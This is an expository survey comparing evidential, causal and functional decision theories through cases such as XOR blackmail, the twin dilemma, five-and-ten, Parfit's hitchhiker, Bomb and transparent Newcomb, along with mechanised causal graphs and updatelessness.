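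Price (1991), in *Agency and probabilistic causality*, uses the same idea to explain causation itself. He argues that a theory that defines causes by probabilities can exclude spurious causes if it appeals to agency and effective strategies. Price and Liu ask whether a causal connection between A and B makes it rational to do A to achieve B, or whether A is a cause of B because it is rational to do A to achieve B. Cartwright's argument fits the first view and Price's proposal fits the second.

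Price's defence needs a reason why the agent may ignore a correlation that everyone else can see. If the reason is that she has better evidence about herself, the defence is a version of the tickle defence and has the same gaps. If the reason is that the lesion doesn't cause free choices, she is relying on a causal belief. *Egan and Agents* proposes a modified EDT that openly relies on some causal knowledge. The agent holds fixed any feature that matters to her and is correlated with her acts but causally independent of them. This would deal with the lesion case, but a joint distribution doesn't show which features are causally independent of her acts.

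### A letter about termites

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a case called "XOR blackmail", after the logical operation "exclusive or", in which self-knowledge is no help. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who never errs finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a certain letter. He sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these is true:

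- She has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- She has termites and will not pay.

She receives the letter, which explains all this. If she pays, she can be certain that she has no termites, so she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, she can be certain that she has them, and she loses $1,000,000. By Jeffrey's formula, she should pay.

But paying doesn't affect the termites. Suppose 10% of houses have them, and compare 1,000 owners who would pay with 1,000 who would refuse:

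| | Owners who would pay | Owners who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 100 | 100 |
| Letters received | 900, all at houses without termites | 100, all at houses with termites |
| Termite damage | $100,000,000 | $100,000,000 |
| Money paid to the predictor | $900,000 | $0 |

Payers have termites as often as refusers do and lose $900 more on average. But among people who receive a letter, every payer has a sound house and every refuser has an infested one. An evidential theorist who thought about this before any letter came would want to be a refuser, since her expected loss would be $100,000 instead of $100,900, but she pays once the letter arrives.

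The correlation here has a different source from the one in the smoking case. Whether a house has termites is independent of whether its owner would pay, but the letter depends on both, so they become correlated once she learns that it has arrived. Knowing her own urges doesn't remove this correlation. Even if she is 99.9% sure that she will pay, her house has termites in all the remaining cases, where she refuses. Jeffrey later amended his theory to require that an act be "ratifiable", meaning that it must still look best supposing she has decided on it, but paying passes that test. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an agent following EDT avoids paying only if she gives paying a probability of zero, so that she can't consider it.

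David Lewis described EDT as "managing the news", and Skyrms gave another example of this. Suppose Newcomb's predictor threatens to show the agent what is in the opaque box before she chooses, unless she pays $100,000. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so she expects that the predictor has forecast this and that she will win about $11,000. If she pays not to look and takes only the opaque box, she expects to net $890,000. She therefore pays $100,000 to avoid relevant information that she could have had for free.

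An evidentialist can defend paying the blackmailer with a reply that Barnett considers. The letter has arrived and the predictor never errs, so if she refuses to pay, there are termites. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem but refuses to pay must then explain why she treats the termites as beyond her influence but not the forecast, which is also in the past. Barnett, who does both, answers that being a one-boxer can cause the predictor to fill the box, whereas being a refuser can't cause termites. But this answer relies on a causal distinction, which a two-boxer doesn't need because she treats both the box and the termites as settled.

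### Ahmed's defence

Ahmed defends evidential decision theory in cases from economics, quantum mechanics and philosophy where causal knowledge seems to make a practical difference. His book discusses in detail the tickle defence, which would remove much of the conflict between evidential and causal decision theory in medical examples. He favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and he uses bets on the past and the laws of nature to argue that following causal decision theory leads to bad choices too.

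This combination is more plausible than either defending every naive use of statistics or trying to make EDT agree with CDT everywhere. It requires that self-knowledge remove the evidence that smoking gives about a lesion but leave the evidence that one-boxing gives about a forecast. That is reasonable if the predictor's record covers people who knew their own minds and the medical statistics don't. But the same reasoning supports paying the blackmailer, because the letter's accuracy doesn't depend on people not knowing their own minds. Someone who finds that payment absurd has a reason to reject EDT even if she accepts Ahmed's treatment of the lesion.

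### The same numbers on two graphs

The smoking table also bears on the dispute about direct and indirect effects. Suppose now that the lesion is damage caused by smoking. Half the population smokes, 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers develop the lesion, and 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it get cancer. The table, and therefore the joint distribution, is unchanged, although the causal arrow between smoking and the lesion is reversed.

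In the original story, making someone smoke leaves her chance of cancer at 50%, so smoking has no direct or indirect effect on cancer. In the new story, it raises her chance from 26% to 74%, and all 48 percentage points of that increase are an indirect effect through the lesion. In both stories, an evidential theorist with no evidence beyond the table calculates an expected utility of −6.4 for smoking and −2.6 for abstaining.

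The table shows that among people with the same lesion status, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often, so we don't need an arrow straight from smoking to cancer in either story. But the table can't show which way the arrow between smoking and the lesion runs. Until we add that arrow, we have no paths along which to divide an effect, and the 48 points could be an entirely indirect effect of smoking or no effect at all.

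## What does it mean for an outcome to depend on the agent's algorithm?

The reversed arrow in the smoking example ran between two physical things, a habit and a lesion. Logical decision theories also draw arrows from the result of a calculation, which isn't physical. The two calculators on opposite sides of the globe were a simple case. The standard example replaces the calculators with an agent and her exact copy, and the sum with a decision.

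### A dilemma against a copy

In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each must either cooperate or defect, and each knows that the other reasons just as she does. The agent cares only about her own winnings, which are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

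These are the payoffs from Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the forecast. A causal decision theorist defects for the same reason that she takes both boxes. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. A follower of FDT cooperates, because her twin's reasoning must end the same way as hers, so she gets $1,000,000 if it ends in "cooperate" and $1,000 if it ends in "defect". An evidential decision theorist also cooperates, because her cooperation would be good evidence of her twin's.

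When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends on the function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation **subjunctive dependence**. Suppose a scribe in Paris copies down a calculator's answer. What she writes depends on the answer causally, and also subjunctively, since she would have written something else if the answer had been different. A calculator in Tokyo that works out the same sum has no causal link to the one in Paris, but both answers depend on the same arithmetic. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not subjunctively dependent, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

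This allows FDT to treat a predictor differently from a lesion. A predictor who models the agent's reasoning computes her decision function, at least approximately, and a lesion does not. So a follower of FDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem and also smokes. Yudkowsky defends this combination by imagining that a causal decision theorist can bind herself in advance. Before the predictor forecasts her choice, she would commit to taking one box, because that would cause the box to be full. She would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that wouldn't protect her from cancer. The two problems therefore differ even by her own standards. But she can accept this and still take both boxes if nobody offered her the commitment in time.

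### Setting the output of a function

FDT grew out of two earlier theories. In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009), the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single act. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010), she adds variables for logical facts to an ordinary causal graph. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. (A journal version of their paper followed in 2020.) The formula is

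EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) × U(o)

Here F is the agent's decision function, x is what she has observed, and do(F(x) = a) sets the function's output for that input. The matching formula for CDT is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, do(A = a)) × U(o)

where A is her physical act. Soares and Levinstein sum up the change as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." The observation x also has a different role. A causal theorist updates on x, which rules out every outcome that conflicts with what she has seen. In FDT, x only determines which output she is setting, so she may still count outcomes that she knows didn't happen.

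Soares and Levinstein motivate the theory with Ahmed's "Random Coin" case. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted whether she will stay or go to Aleppo, and he will be waiting in the predicted city. His predictions are perfect unless she pays $1 for a truly random coin and lets it decide, in which case he can only guess. She values survival at $1,000, and travel is free.

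Let p be her probability that Death is in Aleppo. By the causal calculation, staying is worth $1,000p and leaving is worth $1,000(1 − p), so at least one is worth $500 or more. The coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, so she doesn't buy it, and she dies. By the functional calculation, staying and leaving are both worth nothing, because Death's prediction changes with her decision, so she buys the coin. Refusing to pay a dollar for a 50% chance of survival is hard to defend when the alternative is certain death. The example is weaker support for FDT in particular, since EDT also recommends the coin.

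### Supposing what cannot be true

An algorithm with a given input has only one possible output. If the agent's function yields "cooperate", then "F(x) = defect" is false in the same way as 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,337. A **logical counterfactual** is a claim about what would hold if such a falsehood were true. The usual semantics for counterfactuals can't help with these claims, because it relies on the closest possible world in which the supposition holds, and no possible world fits. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the lack of a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals is the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

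Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes three objections to these suppositions:

- Mathematicians often suppose something false in order to derive a contradiction from it, and anything at all follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.
- The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while she supposes that her function has a different output. But basic arithmetic entails that it doesn't. Her revised degrees of belief then break the laws of probability, which an expected-utility theory needs.
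- The supposition concerns a function that people may use in many problems. If the agent changes its output in one problem, it isn't clear whether she should hold its outputs in the others fixed.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) adds in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a world with different arithmetic would need very different laws of physics. The world he imagines has no atoms or electrons, so imagining it doesn't help an agent decide how many boxes to take.

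Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about both the truth and the falsity of unproved conjectures, although one of the two is probably impossible. This is a fair answer for an agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will do, but it doesn't cover one who already knows. Their formula avoids Schwarz's first objection by taking a graph as given and changing only what lies downstream of the function's output, so a false supposition no longer implies everything. But somebody has to draw that graph, and they say that working out how to do so is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

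Abram Demski, another defender of theories of this kind, replied to MacAskill in comments. He points to logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims without being certain of everything that follows from what one knows. This partly answers Schwarz's objection about probability, but Demski adds that the method has so far produced only something close to an evidential conditional. He thinks the difficulty would count decisively against FDT if some other theory could avoid it.

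He doubts that any can, and Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* presents a similar argument. A causal theorist who imagines defecting while her exact twin cooperates seems to make the same mistake as someone who supposes that 91 is prime in one room and composite in the next. That mistake is more obvious than simply supposing that 91 is prime, which takes a moment to refute (91 is 7 × 13).

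In an example from *Operationalizing FDT* (Hebbar, 2026), someone runs a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances and offers each copy a button. If at least two copies press it, the agent gets $1,000, but if exactly one does, she loses $1. All three copies will make the same choice, so the $1 loss can't occur. A causal theorist who expects the other copies not to press still won't press, for fear of that loss, and so misses the $1,000.

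Schwarz denies that causal theorists imagine anything impossible. When they consider taking one box, they imagine a world in which the agent's decision process leads her to take one box. They can use Lewis's small miracles to say something similar about the copies, since a slight breach of the laws of nature in one brain could make that copy alone press the button. Such a breach is physically impossible, but the causal theorist can accept it without accepting a logical impossibility. Schwarz also asks why FDT needs a mathematical falsehood, when the agent could suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses a certain act. Such a person could exist, so this is an ordinary counterfactual.

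### Five and ten

Instead of using logical counterfactuals, a program could look for ordinary proofs of what it would receive for each act, then choose the best act. The "five and ten" problem shows how this can go wrong. A program with access to its own source code must take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it receives whichever it takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the program takes the five, it gets x, and if it takes the ten, it gets y". If it proves such a statement with x larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

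The program looks certain to take the ten. But let S be the statement "if the program takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0".

1. Suppose the program finds a proof of S. Since S ranks the five above the ten, it takes the five.
2. In that case S is true. The program takes the five and gets $5, so the first half holds. The second half also holds, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its "if" part is false, and the program doesn't take the ten.
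3. The program's proof system can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it can prove that if S is provable, S is true. According to a theorem of Martin Löb's, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement.
4. So a proof of S exists. If the program searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the five.

The proof contains no error. The program never takes the ten, so "if the program takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true in the logician's sense. But "if the program takes the ten, it gets $10" is true in the same sense, so this kind of truth is no use for making a choice. The case is similar to the agent who took $1 instead of $100 because she believed that only a cosmic ray could make her do otherwise. In both cases, a bad prediction about an act leads the agent to reject it, so the prediction is never tested.

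Arbital acknowledges that proof-based agents have "weird edge cases" and that proofs capture the intended kind of supposition only sometimes. Demski thinks a more refined version is promising, in which the agent derives a set of possible worlds from what it can and can't prove, so a deterministic agent still has several possibilities to compare. Any adequate account must imply that the program would get $10 if it took the $10, even when it provably takes the $5.

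### Drawing arrows between logical facts

Hebbar tries to supply the missing graph with the method statisticians use to find ordinary causal graphs. An agent with limited time is uncertain about many logical facts, such as what her own algorithm will output, so she can assign a joint probability distribution to them. She starts with an intuitive graph of which facts depend on which. The graph implies that some facts are independent of each other once others are known. She checks these implications against her probabilities and revises the graph until they match.

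The smoking table could not show whether smoking causes the lesion or the lesion causes smoking, but a third variable can often settle such questions. Suppose that dust at work also causes lesions and is otherwise unrelated to smoking. People in dusty jobs will then have more lesions either way, but they will smoke more than others only if lesions cause smoking.

The same test could work in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent is unsure what she will choose and whether the predictor's program has a bug that sometimes leaves the box empty. The bug makes an empty box more likely but is unrelated to her choice. So the arrow between the choice and the contents of the box can't run from the contents to the choice. Hebbar admits that several graphs may fit one distribution, but expects real situations to include enough variables to rule out the wrong ones. Nobody has shown that logical facts generally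 provide enough variables to do this.

The method also requires the agent to be uncertain. Once she knows a fact, its probability is 1 and no longer varies with anything. Hebbar suggests two ways around this:

- She could go back to an earlier state of her beliefs, before she had worked the fact out. A logical inductor revises its probabilities step by step, so she might use those from an earlier step.
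- She could compare the arguments for two facts. If the shortest argument for both together is shorter than the two separate arguments combined, the arguments share some structure, and the facts count as dependent.

Comparing arguments works even for facts she already knows. But a commenter asked how it would detect negative dependence, where one fact makes another less likely. Another commenter replied that a proof of one fact can never make the other harder to prove, which suggests that the measure misses this kind of dependence.

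### Parfit's hitchhiker

Even with a graph, the agent has to decide what setting a logical variable involves. Hebbar illustrates this with a case from Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to town if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Yudkowsky and Soares put the cost of dying at $1,000,000. The agent is now in town and must decide whether to pay.

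If she reasons from where she is, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs nothing. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. But someone who knows that she will refuse can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her behind. If she ignores the fact that she has reached town, the expected values are:

- Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

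In a physical graph, everything downstream of an act lies in the future, so an agent can't have observed it when she chooses. In a logical graph, "I am in town" is downstream of "my algorithm pays", yet she can already see that she is in town. Hebbar therefore separates the choice of whether to cut the arrows into the output of the agent's algorithm from the choice of whether to forget what she has observed downstream of it. The agent then conditions on the output.

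| | Keep all observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Refuses to pay | Pays |
| Leave incoming arrows | Refuses to pay (this is EDT) | Pays |

In this case, only forgetting the observation matters. An agent who doesn't forget that she is in town gains nothing by paying, whether or not she cuts any arrows in the graph. She would need to have committed earlier to paying.

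Hebbar illustrates the effect of cutting the arrows with a logical version of the termite letter. Early in life, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. Burning the money isn't upstream of her death on the logical graph. If she leaves the incoming arrows in place, burning the money is still evidence that she will live, so she burns it. If she cuts them, she keeps her $10. Hebbar's tentative formulation cuts the arrows, though he is unsure that this is right. He also doubts that anyone could find such a proof unless her death did depend on whether she burned the money.

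Hebbar's proposal has no procedure for forgetting a logical fact while remembering how it bears on others, and the first draft of the graph still comes from intuition. He also thinks the agent should never update on her observations, because she would otherwise count her copies twice.

The standard example is Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice, with no memory of the first time, if it lands tails. On one common view, she should think on waking that tails is twice as likely as heads. If she also counts her decision as settling the bet on both awakenings, she will bet on tails at 4 to 1, when the fair odds are 2 to 1. Hebbar proposes holding her beliefs about the physical world fixed while letting her learn from logical arguments. This requires a distinction between working out a sum in her head and reading the answer off a calculator, which he calls arbitrary.

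### Do two processes run the same algorithm?

FDT depends on facts about which processes compute the agent's decision function, but MacAskill argues that physical facts don't settle this. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The foreign calculator might work out the sum and then reverse its sign, or it might run the same algorithm as the ordinary one, with its makers using the minus sign to mark positive numbers. The physical facts are the same either way. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm also depends on how someone chooses to read the symbols, and that FDT therefore has no definite implications.

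Demski answers that he needs facts about computation anyway. He thinks whether an organism is suffering depends on what it computes, so anyone with a computational view of the mind must face the same problem. This won't persuade someone who rejects that view. A more direct reply is that the foreign machine's display would change with the sum however people read its minus sign. The agent only needs to know that the forecast would change with her decision, and she could know this without deciding whether the two algorithms are identical.

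But MacAskill has another argument that also applies to this reply. On most accounts of computation, one physical process can run a great many algorithms at once, because its states can be matched to symbols in different ways. Part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice of boxes. Demski agrees that a successful account must not have this result. Nobody has yet produced such an account, and Soares and Levinstein say they also lack a theory of when two different algorithms are similar enough to vary together.

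The gap affects ordinary versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor looks only at the agent's nationality. He doesn't model her reasoning, so on the natural reading FDT treats the correlation as a coincidence and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill objects that the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Demski is willing to take both boxes in some of these cases, but thinks others may involve a weaker dependence. For example, if a tenth of Scots choose as the agent does because they read the same fairy tale as children, their choices might change with hers, though perhaps not by enough to alter the forecast.

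### The bomb and the blackmailer

MacAskill also objects to what FDT recommends when the logical dependence is clear. In his case "Bomb", an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb on the left if and only if the simulation took the right box. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. According to a note, it forecast "right", which is why the bomb is in the left box. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor. FDT recommends the left box, because if her algorithm yielded "left", there would almost certainly be no bomb.

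This breaks MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the option with the highest payoff. Demski replies that the principle leaves out how unlikely the situation is. Agents who would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it, while those who would take the right box almost always pay $100. The first policy has the higher expected value unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars, which is $100 divided by the predictor's error rate. Demski compares an agent who complains once she sees the bomb to a gambler who took excellent odds and lost.

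Another commenter points out that the answer depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, the forecast didn't depend on what she would do if she saw one, and she can take the right box without giving up the theory. If it did see a bomb, she can't tell whether she is the simulation. A selfish person might still take the right box, since the choice only matters to her if she is real.

Demski's reply is coherent, but it requires the agent to die for the sake of a bet she has already lost. Bomb is also hard for FDT's defenders to dismiss, because it has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. In both, the agent knows what the predictor did and accepts a loss that made sense only before she knew. Anyone who pays the driver purely for FDT's reason has no principled reason to take the right-hand box in Bomb, provided the simulated agent saw the bomb. The loss is money in one case and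 death in the other, which may explain why many people find FDT's recommendation sensible for the hitchhiker and absurd in Bomb.

Schwarz makes the same complaint with lower stakes. Someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and he will never be in such a position again. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, since the victim can no longer avoid the blackmail. One commenter objected that with a perfect predictor, a person who would refuse could never be in this position. Schwarz answered that his blackmailer is reliable but fallible. Another reader suggested that the victim might exist only in the blackmailer's imagination, and Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real. That reply is stronger here than in Bomb, because the predictor in Bomb runs an actual simulation.

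Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly by claiming that its followers get more of what they want. Schwarz responds that this depends on whom one compares. Among people who are being blackmailed, those who pay do better, but in the whole population, those who would refuse may do better. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about comparisons in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares try to settle the disagreement by considering only "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour and not on how she decides. A causal theorist won't accept that Newcomb's problem is fair in the relevant sense, because the contents of the box are outside the agent's control when she chooses.

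MacAskill suggests evaluating people and acts separately, so being someone who pays the driver may be best even though paying is a mistake once one reaches town. Arbital describes an awkward consequence of this split. Before the predictor arrives, a causal theorist would pay an assistant to threaten to shoot her if she takes both boxes. After the predictor makes its prediction, she would pay the assistant to go away.

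Schwarz prefers to change what agents care about. If each twin valued the other's winnings as much as her own, cooperating would raise their combined winnings from $1,001,000 to $2,000,000 if the other cooperated, and from $2,000 to $1,001,000 if the other defected. A causal theorist with those values would cooperate without needing logical counterfactuals. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like that almost never arise.

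Schwarz also describes a case, "Procreation", in which he thinks FDT does worse even when one compares whole lives. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A man in the same position who follows CDT has no children and a much better life. A commenter argued that the story leads to an impossible regress if every ancestor reasons identically. Schwarz replied that his version requires only that the father probably made the same choice. A defender of FDT could still say that the comparison leaves out the sons who were never born, just as a survey of people in town leaves out the hitchhikers who died in the desert.

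## Do the three accounts differ about the world or about what the agent changes?

A causal decision theorist and a follower of FDT can agree about everything that happens in Newcomb's problem, and they may even draw the same causal graph. Barnett defends policy-based causal decision theory, in which the agent uses the same variables and arrows as an ordinary causal theorist. The ordinary theorist sets the variable for her act and takes both boxes, while Barnett's agent sets the variable for her policy, the rule that fixes which act she takes, and so takes one box. Perhaps the disagreement between the rival theories is not about the facts but only about which variable an agent changes when she chooses.

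### Giving every variable a mechanism

MacDermott and colleagues develop this idea with **mechanised causal graphs**. In an ordinary graph, each variable responds to its parents in some fixed way. A mechanised graph gives each variable one more parent, its mechanism, which determines how it responds to the others. If a heater responds to the temperature of a room, for example, its mechanism is the thermostat setting. The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule, which is the same as her policy when she has only one decision.

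In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows still run from the act and the forecast to the winnings. Arrows also run from the decision rule to the act and to the predictor's method of forecasting, and from that method to the forecast. The graph no longer needs a separate "disposition" to explain why the act and the forecast match, because both depend on the rule.

Let A be the act, R the decision rule, and Obs whatever the agent has observed. The three theories then calculate expected utility as follows:

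- EDT: E[U | A = a, Obs]
- CDT: E[U | do(A = a), Obs]
- FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

An evidential theorist who supposes that she takes one box learns something about her rule, and therefore about the forecast. A causal theorist cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so supposing the act gives her no information about the forecast. A follower of FDT sets the rule itself, which changes both the act and the forecast. (Yudkowsky and Soares have her set only the rule's output for her current observation, but MacDermott and colleagues simplify this to the whole rule.)

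On this reading, FDT is causal decision theory with two changes. The agent chooses a rule instead of an act, and some of the arrows on her graph stand for logical dependence. Newcomb's problem doesn't require the second change, because the predictor studied the agent and an ordinary causal path leads from her rule to the forecast.

### Which copies does a change reach?

The twin case does require it. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, an agent plays against a twin with identical source code. A compiler turns that code into the same policy for both. There are two ways to draw the graph.

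In the first graph, arrows run from the source code to the agent's policy and to the twin's policy, and from each policy to its owner's act. Changing the agent's policy means changing only how her own copy of the code compiled. The twin's policy stays the same, so the agent does better by defecting. In the second graph, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to the twin's. Changing her policy means changing how the code compiles everywhere, so the twin's policy changes too, and she does better by cooperating.

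MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal model must specify how one would measure each variable and how one would intervene on it. The story of the twins leaves open what an intervention on the policy would be, so it fits both graphs. The graphs are also compatible as descriptions of the machines, since everyone can agree that an engineer who altered only one machine would leave the other unchanged. The disagreement is about whether the agent, in making up her mind, is like an engineer who alters one machine or like one who alters both.

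The physical version also has the advantage of being testable, since an experimenter could assign decision rules to agents at random and record what they win. MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to find out by observation or experiment what a logical intervention would do. There is no formal theory of what else would be different if every copy of a program compiled differently, though that change is easy to picture. An engineer could reprogram both twins, but she would first need to know which machines count as copies, and a theory of logical causation is supposed to identify them.

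Barnett tries to avoid logical arrows altogether. The policy variable, on this proposal, stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. Barnett illustrates this with two stories about how the twins came to exist:

- A professor writes a precise decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two graduate students each build an agent that runs it. The policy variable is the writing on the whiteboard. It causes both agents' acts, so each agent should cooperate.
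- The professor writes "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory". The students work separately and happen to build the same algorithm. The policy variable is now one student's design, which has no influence on the other agent, so each should defect.

FDT recommends cooperating in both stories because the two agents compute the same function. Barnett's proposal has the advantage of using only physical causes. But the agent in the second story, like the agent in the first, knows that her twin's algorithm is the same as hers, and she may wonder why the algorithm's origin should matter.

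The choice of physical object can matter even when everyone agrees on the history. In a case that Barnett takes from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher has the original source code of an artificial agent. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 unless the agent pays him $100 to deactivate it, and he will release it only if he is confident that she would pay. Before he decides, she can rewrite herself to always refuse. The ordinary causal calculation assumes that the probability of blackmail is p either way, so she expects to lose $150p if she rewrites herself and $100p if she doesn't. She therefore leaves her code alone.

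Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal theorist who chooses policies would do the same, since nothing she does now affects the researcher's copy. Barnett replies that the theorist's policy *is* the original code, from which the researcher's copy came, so she prevents the blackmail by choosing to be an agent who rewrites herself.

This proposal needs a limit on how far back a policy can go. If determinism is true, the initial state of the universe also fixes what the agent will do, and she presumably doesn't control that state. Barnett excludes that state because it doesn't implement a decision procedure, but concedes that the line between a policy and what influences it can look arbitrary. If a lesion that makes people smoke counted as part of an agent's policy, she would have to give up smoking to avoid cancer.

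### Ignoring what one has seen

FDT's formula also leaves out the agent's observations. MacDermott and colleagues call this **updatelessness**, and they separate it from logical causation with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if he forecasts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full. In this case, the agent sees that the box is full.

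A causal theorist takes both boxes, and this time an evidential theorist does too, because she can already see the million and her choice tells her nothing more about it. A follower of FDT leaves the $1,000 behind. The case for doing so comes from comparing rules, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time:

- Take both boxes on seeing the million: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000
- Take one box on seeing the million, but take the $1,000 if the second box is empty: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

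Evidential theorists often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. MacDermott and colleagues note that the same question applies to evidential theorists in this case. Both kinds of theorist would choose to bind themselves in advance to leaving the $1,000, but both take it if they are still free to choose after seeing the million.

The problem makes sense only if the predictor forecasts the agent's rule rather than her act. If he forecast her act, filling the box whenever he expected her to take one box, an agent who takes one box only when the million is missing would prove him wrong every time. The act would depend on the forecast and the forecast on the act, so the graph would contain a loop, which is avoided if the forecast depends on the rule.

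This problem needs no logical arrows, because the rule physically affects the forecast. A causal theorist who chose among rules and ignored what she saw would therefore leave the $1,000. She would still defect against her twin if she used the first of the two graphs.

A case from Barnett shows that choosing a rule isn't enough to produce this behaviour. A psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $5. If it lands heads, he gives her $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid the $5 on tails. It lands tails. If she compares policies while holding the coin fixed at tails, paying costs $5 and gains her nothing. If she treats the coin as undecided, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$5) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,997.50, and refusing is worth nothing. Barnett thinks she should pay. She knows how the coin landed, and correcting her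 graph wouldn't settle whether she should take that into account.

The agent also can't always act as though she had followed the best plan. In another example, which Barnett developed from a suggestion by Hilary Greaves, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to her. She would get $100 off if she had preregistered last year, but she can't remember whether she did. The best plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. If p is the probability that she preregistered, joining now is worth $100p − $50, so she should join only if p is above one half. Barnett gets this answer by letting the policy cover only the present decision. If it also covered last year's preregistration, the theory would imply that she should join however unlikely it was that she had preregistered. So she needs to decide which decisions her policy covers before she can choose the best one.

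### Six theories

MacDermott and colleagues combine the three kinds of dependence with the two ways of treating observations. They call a theory "updateful" if the agent takes her observations into account.

| Theory | What the agent does in her calculation | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act and observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
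| CDT | Sets the act, conditions on observations | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Sets the act on a logical graph, conditions on observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Sets the rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Sets the rule on a logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

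Whether the agent is updateless is all that matters to the answer in the transparent Newcomb problem, while the answer in the twin case depends only on the kind of dependence the agent considers. In the original Newcomb problem, a causal theorist can arrive at taking one box just by choosing a rule instead of an act. Updateful FDT also takes one box, but does so by reversing the arrow between the rule and the act in its graph, so that choosing an act logically affects the rule.

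EDT and updateful FDT agree on all three problems, but MacDermott and colleagues expect them to differ over the letter about termites. Updateless EDT and FDT also agree on all three, and seem to differ only on problems that some philosophers consider badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. This weakens the case for logical arrows, because an agent could get nearly all of FDT's recommendations from probabilities she can estimate by observing people, without knowing what a logical intervention is. Barnett rejects this substitution because an agent who chose her policy for its news value would give up smoking even when it is harmless.

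### Spohn's change of mind

Some causal theorists think they should take one box in Newcomb's problem without changing their theory. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) says he was an ardent two-boxer from 1976 until a few years before he wrote the paper. He came to find it self-pitying to complain that the problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares list him among the people who explored ideas similar to FDT, but he uses only physical causes.

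Spohn begins with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers an agent $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner will check her intention, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink. She knows this now, so it seems she can't form the intention.

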